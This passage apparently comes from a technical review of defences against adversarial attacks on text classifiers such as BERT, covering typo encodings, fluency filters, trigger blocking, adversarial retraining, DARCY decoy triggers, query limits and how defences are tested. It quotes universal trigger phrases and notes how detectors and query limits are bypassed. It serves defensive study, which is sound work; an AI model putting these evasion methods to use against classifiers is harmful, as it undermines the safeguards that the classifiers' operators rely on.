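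For the same reason, a recogniser should do at least as well against a universal rule as against these attacks, if the rule makes the same kinds of edit. But Pruthi and colleagues never changed the first or last letter of a word, or any word shorter than four letters. A procedure that swaps adjacent *u* and *n* turns "fun" into "fnu", which breaks both limits. The coevolved rules also make up to five edits per text, while Pruthi and colleagues tested the recogniser against at most two.

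*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested a recogniser of this type with up to one typo in each word, which gives "The movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions. Searching only a tiny fraction of each text's versions still cut average accuracy over six tasks from 78.2% to 35.3%.

One defence against typos groups words that could produce the same typo, such as "at" and "aunt", which can both become "aut". It replaces each word with the most common word in its group, without trying to recover the intended word. It assigns each typo to the group of the most common word it could have come from. Larger groups make the system more stable but lose more information, so the method balances stability against information loss.

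On the two tasks for which Jones and colleagues plot the results, most texts have fewer than nine possible inputs left after this replacement, so the researchers can run the classifier on all of them instead of searching. Average accuracy was 76.1% on unmodified texts, about ten points below ordinary BERT. It was 71.3% when they counted a text as correct only if the classifier got every permitted version right. Average accuracy would therefore be at least 71.3% under any universal rule that stays within the permitted edits, because they had already checked every version such a rule could produce.

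The guarantee again assumes that the first and last letters stay in place. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) found that the protection provided by both typo correctors and robust encodings depended on limits like these.

Larger models still have trouble with typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), random keyboard errors in a tenth of the words lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning and question-answering tasks from 90.8% to 81.5%. Spell-checking the text, or having a language model repair it, did not consistently restore accuracy. Four smaller models lost 7 to 12 points on yes/no questions about a passage, the task closest to text classification. These typos were random, so a rule found by searching for harmful changes could lower accuracy further.

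A language model can also correct suspicious word choices, as in *ExplainableGuard* (2025), but an attacker's word is hard to tell from the writer's own. One of the paper's explanations treats "hate" as a substitution meant to invert the sentiment. If a reviewer really did hate the film, removing the word would change the correct label. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a method that hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps, so it doesn't need to identify suspicious ones. The method improved accuracy against several attacks on single texts. If it hid 30% of the words at random, a three-word trigger would still survive intact about a third of the time.

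### Fluency filters

A fluency filter rejects texts that contain very improbable passages. It should score short stretches separately, since a trigger can go unnoticed in a long text. The threshold must still let through unusual names, slang and typos.

Song and colleagues built their natural triggers to show that attacks can be harder to detect than nonsense phrases. A filter strict enough to reject "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" would probably also reject many clumsy but genuine reviews. Filters are even less useful against rules that replace one word with another, since "film" is as fluent as "movie".

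Readability scores are a poor substitute for a fluency filter. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, found a three-word trigger that reduced a fake-news classifier's accuracy to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones. They asked 78 people to rate the readability of articles from 1 to 10. With the trigger, the average rating rose from 7.5 to 7.8 for 50-word articles and fell from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles. Scores from a standard readability formula also hardly changed. The raters judged whole articles, though, so they may have noticed the odd words without finding the article hard to read.

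### Blocking a known modification

A defender who knows a fixed trigger phrase can stop it by blocking any text that contains it. This would cause almost no false alarms for "zoning tapping fiennes", because genuine reviews are very unlikely to contain those three words in a row, but it would be impractical for an ordinary word like "nobody". Even when blocking one trigger succeeds, many others remain effective.

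A replacement rule leaves no fixed phrase for a defender to search for, but a defender who knows the rule "movie → film" can apply it to every text, both when training the classifier and when using it. An original review and the attacker's version then reach the classifier as the same text, so they must get the same label. This works whenever applying the rule a second time changes nothing.

Many rules can change a text again on a second run. For example, a spelling rule that stops after five edits may make five more. Deletions can also make different words identical. Applying "delete the second *o* of *oo*" to every user's text turns "good" into "god".

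A policy is harder still to block because it may change different words in every text. The defender could merge all the synonyms that the policy can exchange, much as Jones and colleagues merge words that share typos, but this would erase some real differences in meaning. The defender could instead retrain the classifier on texts that the policy has modified.

### Retraining on new triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues alternated between attack and retraining:

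1. Train a sentiment classifier on ordinary film reviews.
2. Search for triggers that make it label negative reviews positive.
3. Put randomly chosen triggers from the search in front of training reviews, keeping the correct labels.
4. Train the classifier further, for up to five passes over the data.
5. Search for new triggers against the updated classifier and repeat.

They ran 100 rounds in about two hours. The table compares the original classifier with three versions of the retraining.

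| Training data in each round | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary reviews, plus triggers on 60% of them | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary reviews, plus triggers on all of them | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The headline result is a rise in accuracy from 0.12 to 0.48, but accuracy in the retraining experiment starts at 0.03. The 0.12 matches the accuracy that the paper's grammatical triggers produced in a separate experiment.

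Each round includes a new search, so the improvement probably reflects more than resistance to old triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't say that they ran one last search against the final classifier, but their description of the loop implies it. Even in the best run, the trigger still flips at least 42% of the reviews that the classifier otherwise gets right, compared with at least 96% before retraining. More rounds might lower that share further, since accuracy under attack was only 11% to 23% after 20 rounds.

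The effect of retraining on accuracy for ordinary text is harder to judge. Two of the three versions lost about four percentage points, while the best one gained slightly more than one. But Arockiaraj and colleagues measure accuracy only on the class under attack, and every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 428, the number of negative reviews in their development set. A classifier that had just become more likely to answer "negative" would score better in both columns and worse on positive reviews. Their triggers are also mostly praise, so the retrained classifier may have learned to discount praise at the start of a review. A test on positive reviews would reveal either problem.

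They conclude that the original weakness came from the dataset rather than the model. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the experiment, because retraining on triggers could also fix a weakness with another cause.

### Decoy triggers

DARCY, the defence that Le and colleagues developed, gives the classifier weaknesses that the defender knows about and watches for changes that exploit them. It has three steps:

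1. **Choose decoys.** After one pass of training, DARCY looks for words that move texts of other classes away from those classes inside the network. Decoys for the same class must have similar embeddings, and decoys for different classes must be far apart.
2. **Plant them.** DARCY adds the decoys to a sample of training texts from the other classes and labels the results with the decoys' class. For example, it might put "queen gambit" in some negative reviews and label them positive. The classifier learns this false connection along with its normal task, so a later gradient search for a "positive" trigger tends to arrive at the decoys.
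3. **Detect them.** A second, smaller classifier learns to recognise texts with decoys from the output of the main classifier's last layer. Matching the decoy words themselves wouldn't be enough, because a search may settle on a word close to a decoy.

Choosing five decoys per class took 14 seconds for a film-review dataset with a vocabulary of 19,000 words. These decoys lowered BERT's F1 score on ordinary film reviews slightly, from 84.7 to 84.2.

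Le and colleagues tested the defence on four datasets with three kinds of classifier. With five decoys per class, it detected 95% to 100% of the texts with triggers and raised false alarms on 0.1% to 11% of ordinary texts (3.1% on average). The next table compares it with other detectors on film reviews, with BERT as the classifier. The last two columns show results for a search that Le and colleagues changed to make it less attracted to strong decoys.

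| Detector | Triggers detected | False alarms | Detected, changed search | False alarms, changed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling recogniser | 55% | 52% | 55% | 52% |
| Change in meaning when the first words are removed | 61% | 57% | 64% | 55% |
| Detector trained on triggers from the defender's own searches | 88% | 4% | 95% | 4% |
| DARCY, one decoy per class | 84% | 4% | 51% | 4% |
| DARCY, five decoys per class | 100% | 4% | 85% | 4% |

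The spelling recogniser does little better than guessing, because trigger words are usually spelled correctly. The third detector, which needs no decoys, is a strong competitor. It caught 88% or more of the triggers from the ordinary search on three of the four datasets, but only 37% to 68% on the fourth, a second set of film reviews. Le and colleagues suggest that this dataset has so many accidental links between words and classes that the defender's own searches missed some.

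A false-alarm rate of 4% can still be a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 incoming texts contain a trigger, DARCY might catch all 100 but also flag about 4,000 ordinary texts. Only one flagged text in 41 would be an attack. DARCY is therefore better suited to flagging texts for a second check than to deleting them automatically.

The decoys are also working triggers, so the classifier is safe only while the detector runs on every text. They offer little protection against spelling rules or policies, because nothing in these favors decoy words. The evolutionary search on Jev might have missed the decoys too, since its small vocabulary was mostly words about questions and answers.

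In Le and colleagues' own tests, detection fell sharply when the attacker had access to the detector. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) reported much weaker detection against attackers who knew of the defence.

### Limits on queries and probabilities

The owner of a commercial classifier can slow a black-box search by limiting each user's queries. The shortest of Liu and colleagues' nine universal searches tested 2,003 phrases on ten texts each, or about 20,000 queries. That takes under 20 minutes at the speed they measured, but it would take 20 days from one account limited to 1,000 queries a day.

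Pruthi and colleagues note that a real attacker may be able to query a classifier only a few times, so their figures describe the worst case. A query limit affects a universal trigger only during the search. It would constrain a policy such as XARELLO on every new text, since each may take about 200 queries. An attacker who has the weights, or who searches on their own similar model, avoids the limit.

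Returning less precise probabilities removes some of the feedback that guides a search. Suppose a phrase raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.04 on every text. Jev rounds to the nearest 0.01, so the search can detect the increase. If it rounded to the nearest 0.1, both values would become zero. If it returned only labels, the search couldn't detect any increase too small to change the label.

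Rounding the probabilities makes the search harder but doesn't guarantee protection, since the coevolved spelling rules fooled a classifier on more than a third of texts even though the search used only labels. None of the experiments described here ran the same universal search with different amounts of rounding, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rounding also makes the service less useful to honest users, who may need to know whether an answer is 55% or 95% certain.

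### Testing a defence with a new search

An attack on a defended classifier may fail because the defence works or because the search was poor. Jones and colleagues note that accuracy under a search that doesn't try every permitted change is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst one. Adding a stronger search can lower this estimate but not raise it.

Old triggers are a particularly weak test of a defence, and so are old rules, like the ones Ribeiro and colleagues used after retraining. If a trigger flips 70% of reviews before retraining and 5% afterwards, but a new search finds another trigger that flips 60%, the retraining has removed one trigger and left most of the weakness in place. General-purpose attacks can also miss a weakness. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its method with such attacks from the TextAttack library and leaves newer and more specialised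 ones to future work.

A fair test of a defense runs a new search against the whole system, including any spelling corrector, filter or detector. A modified text should count as a successful attack only if it passes the filter, the classifier mislabels it, and its original label is still correct. The search needs at least the budget that succeeded against the undefended classifier, several starting points, and a separate run for each pair of original and target classes. Researchers should also report false alarms and accuracy on unmodified texts for every class, since a filter that rejects everything would stop every attack.
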